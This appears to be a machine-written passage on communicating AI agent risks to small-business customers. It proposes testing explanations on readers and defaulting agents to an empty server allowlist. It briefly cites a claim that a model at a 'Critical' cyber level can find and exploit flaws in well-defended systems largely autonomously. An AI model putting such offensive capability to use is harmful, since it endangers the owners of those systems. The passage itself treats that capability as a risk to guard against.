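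Plain wording probably helps. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a shorter companion to the card, explains in one sentence that a model at the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, given suitable tools, can discover new flaws and use them against many well-defended systems largely on its own. A shopkeeper could understand most of that sentence, but only a test with readers could show whether the shopkeeper would then set up an address list.

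Builders should run such a test before they publish, since it would be cheap. They could give the 150-word explanation to 50 people who resemble their customers, let them keep the text, and ask whether a newly installed agent can contact a supplier's server. If 40 answered correctly, the share of similar readers who would do so is probably between 67% and 89%. Builders could then move the warning to the first sentence and repeat the test with 50 new people.

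The builder should also watch what testers do, because someone may answer every question correctly and still start the agent with an empty address list. If many testers do this, the builder should change the default so that the agent can't contact any server until the customer has entered an address.
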